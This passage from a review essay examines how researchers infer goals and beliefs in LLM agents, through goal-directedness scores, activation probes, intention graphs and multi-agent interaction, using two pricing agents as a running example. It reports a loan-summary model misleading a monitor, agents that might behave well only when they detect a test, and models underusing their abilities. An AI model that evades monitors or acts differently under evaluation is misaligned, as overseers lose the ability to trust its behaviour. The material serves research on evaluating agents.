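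The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs in each setting. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they appeared to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

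The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they did no better than other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build, so they received lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the method measures a general tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below what its abilities allowed.

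The method assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one; otherwise, the researchers will underestimate its ability. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that takes few measurements could be very effectively pursuing a different goal, such as brevity, that its developers may have trained into it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the way people and animals weigh a task against goals such as saving energy. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the simulator's replies. The scores are a poor guide to current agents, but an investigator could run the same comparison on a newer model.

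### Looking for beliefs and plans inside the model

A model may also fail because it has a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model had to move through a grid, one square at a time, to reach a goal square. It could see the whole grid as text, so it did not need to explore or remember. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

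In initial behavioural tests, the model chose good moves less often as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply biased towards one direction.

In one version, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the runs with a door might have concluded that the model wanted the key purely as a means to the goal, but the second version casts doubt on that.

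The researchers then trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from a model's activations. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was much less accurate about walls. On 11 × 11 grids, a simpler linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the best probe.

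The researchers used the probe's answers to reconstruct a map for each step, then checked whether the model's move was optimal on that map. On average, 82.5% of moves were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

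This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Averaged across grid sizes, the real grid accounted for about 87% of the model's moves, more than the reconstructed map did. The reconstructed map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also increases the number of moves that count as correct. Some mistakes would also match the map by chance, since an agent has only four directions and two are often equally good.

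The probes also recovered some information about the model's plans. A probe correctly predicted the next move 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded afterwards. From the earlier activations, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The map was harder to recover from activations recorded after reasoning. The researchers interpret this as a shift in the model's focus during reasoning, from the overall layout to the immediate move.

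A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once, at the grid text or just before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. They accept that they have not yet shown that the information they decoded causes the model's behaviour.

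The same approach could help explain A's price. An investigator could run A in many simulated markets, train a probe to predict from its activations whether B will match a cut, and then apply the probe to A's activations on an ordinary day. If she then changed the relevant activations and A cut its price to 9, she would have good evidence that A had been holding its price because of how it expected B to respond. She would need access to A's weights.

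*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why a probe might find nothing even when an agent has a recognisable strategy. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often use a certain kind of attack, and an opponent can exploit this pattern. But the program need not contain anything that represents such attacks, because each one can result from a separate search. Likewise, A may have a consistent policy towards B without any single internal feature that corresponds to it.

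### Explaining an agent from the outside

When investigators can't inspect an agent, they can still use inferred intentions to explain its actions. In *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024) want explanations that begin with a short answer and give more detail on request. If someone asks a cleaning agent why it moved up, it might answer that it wanted a sponge. Asked why it moved up for the sponge, it would add that it believes the sponges are there, and then that it can see one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think that attributing beliefs and intentions to AI systems helps people understand and predict them, though they don't think the systems really have either, because the systems lack consciousness.

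*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce such answers without seeing the agent's program. An investigator watches the agent and sorts what she sees into a limited number of situations, described in words she understands. She then builds a graph that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what usually happens next. She also proposes desires the agent might have. From the graph and these desires, the method calculates a number for how strongly the agent intends to fulfil each desire at a given moment.

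For A, one situation might be "both sellers charge 10, and B matched the last cut". If A nearly always charges 10 in this situation and usually earns a steady profit afterwards, the graph could support the answer that A held its price to protect that profit. The investigator could also ask what A is trying to do now, how it is likely to do it, and whether a particular price helps or hinders A in fulfilling the desire she has proposed for it.

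A detailed graph describes the agent more reliably, but fewer people can understand it. The investigator can adjust this trade-off by setting how much commitment an agent must show before an intention counts. If the agent spends long periods in situations where it seems to have no intention, the investigator can propose further desires and try again. But an intention can appear in the results only if someone has proposed the desire behind it. If nobody proposed that A wanted to keep B's price up, the investigator would explain A's conduct in some other way or leave it unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues themselves say that recognizing an opaque agent's intentions from observation alone is an open problem, and they are unsure whether it has a solution.

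### Several goals fit the same behaviour

The difficulty is well known from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for every outcome, for example, fits any behaviour, because every choice is then optimal. The investigator must also make an assumption about the agent's skill. If A keeps its price at 10 when a cut would earn it more, it may care about B's profit, or it may want profit for its own owner and calculate badly.

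MEG allows for different levels of skill, but two goals can still predict the same choices equally well. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to new situations, and if the investigator can observe everything and design the situations. They doubt that LLM agents meet these conditions. They also mention Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that behavioural measures face further problems when several agents interact.

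An observer also doesn't know what an agent believes about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of how the world works, and derive bounds on what anyone can infer from its past behaviour about its behaviour in a new environment.

An example shows why there must be some limit. Suppose one version of A believes that B will match any price cut, and another believes that the marketplace hides listings priced below 10. Both want profit for their owner, and both charge 10 every day. If the investigator fixes B's price at 10, the first version cuts to 9 and the second doesn't. The second would look like a seller that wants the highest combined profit or merely repeats its price, although it has the same goal as the first. The investigator would also have to test its belief about the marketplace,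 for instance by showing it visible listings priced at 9.

The best reply is that behaviour is still informative even though there is a limit to what it can reveal. Each new experiment rules out some combinations of goal and belief, and an owner who wants to know what A will do on this marketplace may not care about differences that would show up only in bizarre circumstances. Bellot and colleagues themselves regard beliefs, intentions and goals as the most natural terms for predicting what agents will do. Smith and colleagues add that some vagueness is normal even with people. A man who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no belief about the keycard at all.

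This reply works only if the agent behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with harmful goals could behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals. If A recognised the investigator's simulated market as a test, it might cut its price there and keep charging 10 in the real one. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, but evidence from A's activations might.

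### When neither beliefs nor goals are known

Smith and colleagues describe the problem for language models in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know any two, we can often work out the third. With an animal, we can usually assume a desire for food or safety and infer from its actions what it believes. We can also see a language model's actions, but both its beliefs and its desires are uncertain. Researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, or whether it has any.

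Its beliefs can also change with the text it receives. If the investigator writes in A's prompt that B will never change its price, A may believe her, or it may treat the sentence as part of a story and play a seller in it. If A then cuts its price, the cut might show what A wants, or only what A thinks such a seller would do. GPT-4's refusal to translate the instructions raises the same problem, since a change meant to affect one belief may have affected its goals too.

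An action that looks strategic may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor or simply have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. Either way, the summaries would mislead the monitor. Similarly, A could have learned to copy a competitor's price without considering what the competitor would do next.

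Smith and colleagues suggest testing such cases by changing what the agent has reason to believe. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely.

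For A, the investigator could change the evidence instead of the instructions. She could give A a month of price records without comment, in one version with B responding to each price cut after a week and in another with B responding the next day, and compare A's choices. If A cuts its price only when B is slow, its choices evidently depend on how B responds, and copying is a poor explanation. If A still charges 10 when B is slow, it may be acting from habit or may not have noticed the delay. To help decide between these, she could separately ask A how long B usually takes to respond.

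A is easier to interpret than a chatbot in one respect, because it sets prices as well as writing about them. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses has no clear distinction between what it says and what it does, so when it contradicts itself, there is no more reason to take one statement as its real belief than the other. If A tells its owner that B will match any price cut but undercuts B whenever it can, the investigator has a reason to trust A's prices over its words.

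## The view that behaviour must be explained from interaction among agents

To find out what A wants, an investigator can fix B's price at 10 or make B slow to respond, then record what A does. But on the real marketplace, B sets its price partly in response to A's earlier prices, and A then responds to B. Holders of the fifth view think an explanation of A's price has to start with this exchange, because A's instruction, weights and stored plans may be compatible with several prices until one considers what B does.

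People who hold this view accept that training and instructions matter. But they argue that an agent may act differently with different partners, and that interaction may produce a lasting pattern, such as two sellers both charging 10, that neither agent aimed for.

### From feedback loops to a sociology of machines

The idea is much older than language models. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, trace it to cybernetics, a movement of the 1940s and 1950s that studied control and communication. In a feedback loop, a thing affects itself through its effects on other things, which makes it awkward to talk about causes in the usual way. A's price is in such a loop because today's price influences B, whose reaction influences A's price tomorrow.

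In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), Woolgar considered how sociology and AI research might be combined, and found that existing discussions took a restricted view of what sociology could do. Actor–network theory treated social order as the product of networks that include both people and things. Kathleen Carley, Allen Newell and others later listed what a program would need in order to stand in for a person in a social simulation. It had to perceive, remember, divide up tasks, communicate, and have a model of the other agents and of the organisation. They admitted that they had achieved everything except the models of other agents. Agent A would need such a model to expect agent B to match a price cut.

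Campedelli (2025) argues in *A Criminology of Machines* that interaction between machines is now a distinct type, alongside interaction among people and between people and machines, and that researchers know almost nothing about it.

### Four questions about a machine's behaviour

*Machine behaviour*, a 2019 review by Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, sets out the full programme for the science of machine behaviour that Rahwan and Cebrian called for. It adapts four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals, and each question has its own answer for seller A.

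| | What the question asks | A possible answer for A |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | What triggers the behaviour and produces it now? | The script sends the model B's price, and the model returns 10 |
| **Development** | How did this machine acquire the behaviour? | The model read about price wars in training, and A has since seen B match two cuts |
| **Function** | Which consequences keep the behaviour in use? | A earns a steady profit, so its owner keeps it running |
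| **Evolution** | How did earlier designs and conditions lead to it? | The developer adapted older pricing software that never undercut a rival |

A bird's song depends on what the bird learned and on the history of its species, and Rahwan and colleagues think a complete explanation must include both.

Function is easy to confuse with motive. Suppose many pairs of agents sell different items on the marketplace. In some pairs both agents keep the price at 10 and each earns 200 a day, while in others both have cut it to 9 and each earns 150. If owners replace their agents with copies of the more profitable ones, holding the price may become the usual practice. Its profitability would explain why it spread, even if no agent or owner wanted high prices across the marketplace. Rahwan and colleagues describe something similar in finance, where firms copy successful trading strategies as developers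 change jobs or rivals work out how the strategies operate.

Researchers can ask the four questions about a single machine, a collection of machines, or a mixed group of machines and people. Most work in machine learning concerns single machines. Rahwan and colleagues argue that one machine's behaviour may make little sense until someone looks at the collection it belongs to.

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, focus on groups that mix people and machines, and call for a "new sociology of humans and machines". They count a machine as social if it and others influence each other's behaviour. Adding such machines to a human group can change the outcome because machines act differently from people, people treat machines differently from other people, and the mere suspicion that machines are present can change how people treat one another.

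In one experiment reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues, groups of people had to coordinate across a network. Bots that behaved slightly randomly helped the groups succeed sooner, provided the bots held central positions. They even reduced conflicts between pairs of people who had no direct contact with a bot. In other studies, a few bots that always cooperated did more good when they were spread across many players than when they shared the same partners. An investigator who examined only the bot's program could not have predicted these differences, because the program was the same in either position. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the approach and did not search the literature systematically, so their review shows that such effects occur but not how common they are. Most of the machines they reviewed were also much simpler than LLM agents.

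### Behavioural science for AI agents

Research programmes that began in 2025 apply this approach to language models. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) compare the model in an agent to a person's brain, because each makes action possible without determining it. They want researchers to observe agents in realistic settings, change those settings to test hypotheses, and interpret the results using social science theories. For an individual agent, they look at its tendencies, the rules and culture around it, and the feedback it gets from others.

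*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which grew out of a spring 2025 workshop, is closer to the methods of single-agent experimenters. It proposes estimating the objective that an agent acts as if it were maximising, much as economists infer people's preferences from their choices. For instance, researchers might have an agent divide money with a partner in a series of games, then estimate how much weight it seems to give the partner's payoff. The estimate summarises the agent's behaviour and does not describe its internal workings.

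Four problems make such estimates hard to interpret:

- A model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers have to report a distribution.
- Its answers change with the wording of the question, so they should try many wordings.
- A company can alter a model without telling anyone, so a result may apply only to the version that researchers tested that day.
- One model may have several modes of behaviour with different apparent objectives, and the context determines which of them appears.

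If agent A acts like a tough competitor when agent B's messages are hostile and like a partner when they are friendly, a single estimate of what A wants will describe neither case well. The investigator also has to find out which messages cause which behaviour.

Even a simple experiment can change more than the investigator intends. *AI Behavioral Science* cites work by Gui and Toubia, who told a language model that a product's price was high and found that the model inferred that competitors' prices were high too. An investigator who tells agent A only about its own price may therefore also change what A expects of agent B.

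### Person and situation

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) give the fifth view its most explicit form in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They start from a long dispute in psychology about whether people's behaviour depends mainly on their stable traits (the person) or their circumstances (the situation). Interactionists hold that it depends on both, and on how the two combine.

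For an LLM agent, the person corresponds to what training has put into the weights, including much knowledge of how people behave. The situation corresponds to the context, which is everything the model currently receives as input, such as its instructions, messages from other agents and the record of what has happened so far. Models adapt to this input without any change to their weights, a process called in-context learning.

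Consider a hypothetical test of how the model and the price history combine to affect what A charges. Suppose an investigator runs A on two different models, gives each model one of two price histories, and records the share of days on which A charges 10.

| | B matched A's earlier cuts | B ignored A's earlier cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 90% | 20% |
| **Model 2** | 60% | 55% |

The history changes the result by 70 percentage points for model 1 and by 5 for model 2. The history and the model therefore each affect A's price by an amount that depends on the other.

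Some evidence already fits this view. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bigelow and colleagues could change a model's behaviour either by altering its activations directly or by changing its prompt. Ferrarotti and colleagues also cite evidence that groups can acquire biases that their members lack individually.

The comparisons Ferrarotti and colleagues draw with sociology are looser. One uses George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "me", a person's internalised social attitudes, and the spontaneous "I". It likens the "me" to what a model learned in training and the "I" to its response in context. But people acquire social attitudes largely by dealing with others, whereas a model learns most of its social attitudes from text, before it has dealt with anyone. The comparison is useful for raising questions, but it isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

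### The update rule, with two sellers

Ferrarotti and colleagues define their subject as a group of independent agents that each pursue their own goals and have no direct incentive to teach or learn from one another. All of them both influence others and react to them, unlike someone who learns by watching a video. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for n agents is:

(d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t))

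hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

Here hᵢ is agent i's internal state, dᵢ is the social information it receives about the other agents, and eᵢ is what it observes of its surroundings. The exchange function φₜ determines each agent's social information from the current states of all the agents. The learning function fᵢ then determines agent i's new state from dᵢ and eᵢ.

To run the rule with the two sellers, let each agent's state be just the price it charges. The marketplace tells each seller the other's last price, and each also observes its unit cost, which stays at 6. Both agents run on the same model with the same instruction, so they share one function, f:

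*Charge 10 if the other seller charged 10 or if the unit cost is above 9. Otherwise charge 9.*

A starts at 10 and B at 9. In the first round, A learns that B charged 9, and B learns that A charged 10. Their new prices are

h_A(1) = f(6, 9) = 9 and h_B(1) = f(6, 10) = 10.

In the second round, A learns that B charged 10, and B learns that A charged 9:

h_A(2) = f(6, 10) = 10 and h_B(2) = f(6, 9) = 9.

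| | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10 | 9 | 0 | 300 |
| **Round 1** | 9 | 10 | 300 | 0 |
| **Round 2** | 10 | 9 | 0 | 300 |

The sellers swap prices indefinitely and earn 150 a day each on average, though neither has a rule to alternate. If both had started at 10, they would have stayed there and earned 200 each. If both had started at 9, they would have stayed at 9. The same two agents can therefore produce three patterns, depending on their starting prices.

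The example also shows how far back an explanation may have to go. In round 2, A charges 10 because B did so in round 1, and B did so because A had charged 10 at the start. Suppose that A's model, which is partly random, had answered 10 instead of 9 in round 1. Both sellers would then have been at 10 and stayed there. Someone who asked on day 30 why A charged 10 would need to know about that one random answer four weeks earlier, because A's instruction and goals would look the same in a market where the price was 9.

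The example of the two sellers also answers an objection that Ferrarotti and colleagues discuss, that models with similar training converge on similar behaviour, so a group of them adds little beyond a single model. The sellers are identical, yet their starting prices determine whether buyers pay 9 or 10.

A's previous state is not an input to f, so it can affect A's next state only through the exchange function, which covers the actions an agent takes and those it witnesses. This suits an LLM agent, since the model keeps nothing between calls except what the software puts back into its input. If A writes private notes, they must count in the formula as information that A sends to itself.

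The rule provides a way to describe interactions but does not by itself predict them. Its functions could take almost any form, so no behaviour would contradict it. To explain a particular market, researchers have to find out how A and B each respond to what they see, and the obvious way is to experiment on them separately, as holders of the fourth view do. A critic could add that the alternating prices follow entirely from the two sellers' rules and starting prices. Interactionists can agree, because working out those prices means following the exchange between the sellers step by step.

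### Agents that arrive already trained

Before LLM agents, researchers studied learning in groups mainly through multi-agent reinforcement learning. The agents usually start with almost no knowledge, try actions and adjust their weights to earn more reward. In work that Ferrarotti and colleagues review, agents trained this way learned to imitate others and to seek information from them without any special mechanism for doing so.

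Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that theories of such agents don't carry over to LLM agents, because the two differ in several respects.

| | Agents trained from scratch | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Where social skills come from** | Trial and error with other agents | Mostly human text, before the agents meet |
| **Where the goal comes from** | A numerical reward | An instruction in ordinary language |
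| **What changes as they interact** | Their weights | The text in their context |
| **How researchers usually assess them** | Total reward and speed of learning | Success at the task and quality of communication |

If A had started with no prior knowledge, it might have set prices at random until it learned that cuts provoked B. An investigator could then explain its price of 10 by the rewards it had received. But an LLM agent might charge 10 on its first morning, before B had done anything, because it had read about price wars, and rewards from this market could not explain that price.

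The argument is largely sound, but the contrast is incomplete. The profits at 9 and 10 are the same for both kinds of agent, so an analysis of their incentives still applies. Ferrarotti and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a model's calculations on examples in its context can resemble small learning steps. Developers can also train language models by having them play against each other, which does change the weights through interaction.

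La Malfa and colleagues draw a different lesson from the fact that language models learn mostly from text. They say that these models lack native social behaviour, and that developers should train them among other agents and use established methods for multi-agent systems instead of inventing new frameworks. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that their own questions, such as how influence spreads, would remain however developers trained the agents. That seems right, but the answers could differ a great deal, because agents with social training might respond to one another in ways that researchers could not predict from today's experiments.

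### What makes a population of agents a society

The update rule applies to as few as two agents. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for calling a population a society.

| Condition | What it requires | Systems that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual objectives** | Each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even against the other agents or the platform | A planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to write code together |
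| **Rules and governance** | Shared rules cover what agents may do, what they can see, and what happens in disputes and violations | Agents that deal with one another across the open internet without a common protocol |
| **Autonomy** | The agents themselves make most of the decisions | Trading programs that rigidly follow the strategies of the firms that run them |
| **Scale and complexity** | A large population interacts over time and produces patterns that its members don't explain one by one | Two or three agents that negotiate prices, or chatbots that serve billions of people but don't affect one another |

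Agents can have individual objectives even if they all want the same kind of thing. A thousand traders that each want profit for their own firm meet the condition, because each would pursue its profit at the expense of the rest. The members of the coding team do not meet it, because they have different jobs but no interests of their own. Lee and colleagues call the trading programs a society of firms because the patterns the programs produce result from choices that people made.

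A and B could meet the first three conditions, but two agents are too few to make a society on this definition. An investigator can explain their prices by their interaction, but not by a society.

Lee and colleagues claim that no existing system meets all four conditions. In one well-known simulation of a small town, the agents made their own decisions but shared cooperative goals. Another simulation had 10,000 agents and produced political polarisation, but its designers fixed the rules and gave the agents cooperative objectives. Market experiments give sellers competing objectives, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues add enforced rules, but the markets are small and the protocols rigid. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but its public posts don't show how much the agents decided for themselves and how much their users told them to write.

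This evidence supports a weaker claim about Moltbook than the general one. Lee and colleagues show that nobody can tell from the public record whether Moltbook meets the conditions, so it may. Their review also focuses on research systems. They set no minimum number of agents and accept that other conditions may be necessary, so two researchers could apply the list to the same marketplace and disagree.

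### Human concepts and machine behaviour

Concepts from human society can mislead an investigator about machines. For example, Wikipedia's editing bots sometimes undo each other's changes over long periods, which would look like a feud if people did it. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, these encounters rarely reflect a direct conflict of opinion between bots. They are mostly routine maintenance or the result of disagreements between the bots' owners.

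Generalisations about older machines can also mislead when applied to LLM agents. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as less open to social influence than people, which was reasonable for the simple programs they reviewed. But Lee and colleagues cite later work in which LLM agents changed their choices to match those of others when they were unsure and the others seemed confident.

A more basic objection is that social action requires abilities that machines lack. The Washington Spectator describes a 1991 article by the sociologist Alan Wolfe, who thought that people are agents because they can interpret ambiguous situations, and that machines cannot. The sociologist Collins has similarly argued that computers will not match human performance until they are embedded in social life. LLM agents handle ambiguous language far better than the machines Wolfe had in mind, but whether they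 interpret it as people do is still disputed.

Interactionists can study behaviour without settling that dispute. Ferrarotti and colleagues use human sociology as a source of hypotheses and expect it to explain machine groups only in part. Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, warns that an agent that tells another "I trust you" may not mean what a person would. Researchers should instead measure patterns, such as whether an agent accepts another's offers more often after receiving help from it. But "trust" would then refer only to a pattern of acceptance, which would not show the agent's motive for accepting.

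### Whether "society" is a metaphor

One could also object that programs that exchange text form a society only metaphorically. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses "social actor" for anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others in a social system, and states that the term does not imply consciousness or moral agency. This partly answers the objection, because the definition requires only influence on others' behaviour. But a simple program that always posts B's last price would qualify as well as A does, so we cannot infer an agent's intentions from the label.

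Bülbül's proposal is easier to test. The sociologist Émile Durkheim called patterns "social facts" if, like a language, they exist outside any individual and constrain what individuals do. Bülbül defines an "artificial social fact" as a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among artificial agents, can't be reduced to any one agent's behaviour, and then shapes what other agents do.

Suppose both sellers are at 10 and A's owner replaces A with a new agent, C, that follows the same pricing rule. C sees that B charged 10 and does the same, though it had no part in setting that price. The pattern has outlasted one of the agents that produced it and shaped its replacement's behaviour. If C had ignored B and cut to 9, the pattern would have ended. An experimenter can therefore test for such a pattern by replacing an agent, without deciding whether the agents form a society. Bülbül thinks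 it would be premature to say that they do.

### When the context disappears

Interaction has lasting effects on a person, but it normally doesn't change an LLM agent's weights. Ferrarotti and colleagues concede that behaviour which emerged in one context may disappear when the agent moves to another, especially if its records don't move with it. If A's owner deletes A's memory, A loses its record that B matched its cuts. One might conclude that the trained model is the real agent and that its social history is only a temporary influence.

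But a temporary cause still explains the behaviour it produced. If A held its price last Tuesday because of what it had read about B, that remains the explanation even if someone deleted the text on Wednesday. Agents can also keep records and retrieve them later, so a context may last for months.

A group can preserve a pattern that one of its members has lost. Under the sellers' pricing rule, A would go back to 10 after a restart as soon as it saw B's price. The price of 10 would disappear only if something reset B too, for example if both owners restarted their agents on the same morning and both agents began at 9. An investigator can use this to separate the influences on A. If A returns to 10 only when B is charging 10, then B's conduct is sustaining the price. If A charges 10 with an empty memory and no information about B, its training or its instruction more probably explains the price.

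Even then, past interaction may have played a part. Ferrarotti and colleagues leave open whether continual interaction could eventually reshape the tendencies models bring with them. If a developer trained A's next model on a year of the marketplace's records, the new model might hold prices from its first day because earlier sellers had done so.

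## Can a goal be attributed to an agent apart from the agents around it?

Korinek and Balwit treat an agent's goals and its actions as two descriptions of the same thing. If we know everything an agent wants in a given environment, we can work out what it will do, except when it values two actions equally, and if we see what it does, we can infer what it wants. But seller A's environment includes seller B, which reacts to A's prices. Researchers who experiment on single agents treat B as a condition they can fix or vary while they study A. Interactionists doubt that what this method finds should be called A's own goal.

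*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this account, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' shows how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has by itself. Several of the paper's arguments would apply equally to an agent with no others around it, so they support interactionism less than they may seem to.

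### Goals out of reach and goals of different grain

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that moves towards cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard take the cheese away. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so nobody could tell a mouse searching for it from one wandering at random. The measure gives 0 for any outcome an agent can't affect. No mouse could score higher than 0 on this grid, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

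This is correct, though Rajcic and Søgaard count it among the technical problems that researchers could easily fix. As a result, a score of 0 sometimes means "no evidence". Other agents matter because they often determine what an agent can achieve. Suppose A wants B to leave the market. If B's owner would close after a bad month, A's price affects whether B leaves. If the owner has unlimited money, no price would drive B out, and A would score 0 for that goal even with the same model and instruction.

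A goal can also be described more or less specifically. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, for its own sake or to stave off hunger. We can always add another condition to the description, and the mouse's behavior may fit both versions. The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together possible rewards that a given learning method can't tell apart even with unlimited data. It adds that ambiguity matters less for some uses than for others. If A's owner only wants to forecast next week's price, it doesn't matter whether A wants profit this month or this year, provided both lead to a price of 10. This ambiguity arises even for a mouse on its own, so it isn't specific to agents that act among others.

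An argument closer to the question is that an agent's surroundings help determine what its goal is. A mouse may be after cheese although all it registers is something yellow. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. Similarly, suppose A's notes include a rule never to undercut the cheapest rival. A spares B while B is the cheapest, and the same rule leads it to spare C if C, a new seller, takes B's place. An investigator who read only A's notes couldn't say which seller A was sparing, but she could still predict A's price in either case. She needs to know much less about the other sellers to predict what A will do than to say whom its goal concerns.

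### Two mice and two sellers

In Rajcic and Søgaard's main example, two mice are on a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows where the cheese is, but each can smell it and observe the other. If both benefit when either finds the cheese, they can cooperate. If they are racing for it, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Even if mouse b can watch mouse a move first, b has to work out whether a is heading away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that understanding either mouse's strategy requires recursive reasoning about what each thinks the other is thinking.

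They also point out that a causal diagram of the two mice contains a loop, so the usual way of calculating probabilities doesn't work. This argument is less persuasive, because the loop comes from showing each choice as a cause of the other at the same moment. There is no loop if A's price today depends on B's price yesterday, and B's price today depends on A's price yesterday. The bluff is the harder problem, and the sellers face a version of it too.

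Suppose A and B have both charged 10 for weeks. If B would stay at 10 whatever A did, A could earn 300 a day instead of 200 by cutting its price. In that case, A's staying at 10 counts against the idea that it seeks its own profit, and fits the goal of maximizing combined profit.

Now suppose that B copies whatever A charged the day before, and that A gives each day's profit d times the weight of the previous day's, where d is between 0 and 1. If A holds its price, the weighted total is

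200 + 200d + 200d² + … = 200 / (1 − d)

and if A cuts to 9 for good, it is

300 + 150d + 150d² + … = 300 + 150d / (1 − d).

Holding is at least as good when 200 ≥ 300(1 − d) + 150d, which means d is at least 2/3 (at exactly 2/3, both totals are 600). A brief cut doesn't help at these values of d. If A charged 9 for one day and then went back to 10, it would earn 300 and then nothing while B caught up, compared with 200 + 200d for holding, so the cut pays only if d is below 1/2.

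With d at 0.9, the totals are as follows.

| | B's price stays at 10 | B copies A's last price |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds at 10** | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **A cuts to 9 for good** | 3,000 | 1,650 |

Whether the weeks at 10 are evidence for or against profit-seeking therefore depends on which model of B the investigator uses. The investigator also has to know d. If d were 0.5, holding would be worth 400 and cutting 450, so an impatient profit-seeker would cut even though B copied it.

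Even so, A's goal need not be a fact about both sellers, because what matters is what A expects B to do, and A can be wrong about that. If B's price were fixed but A had good reason to think that B copied A's price, a patient profit-seeker in A's position would still hold its price. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, criticises cognitive science for studying one mind at a time, and treats an agent's picture of other agents' intentions as part of that agent's own state. On this description, a full account of A has to mention B but still describes only A.

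### A probe on a thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that an investigator could find out what A expects and wants by looking inside its model, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, so that the animals could reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

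To test the idea, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required separating points from two clusters, but each used a different pair of clusters. A straight boundary was enough to solve either task, so training was sure to succeed. They then tested whether a second program, called a probe, could identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, both a linear and a non-linear probe did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable at the level of weights.

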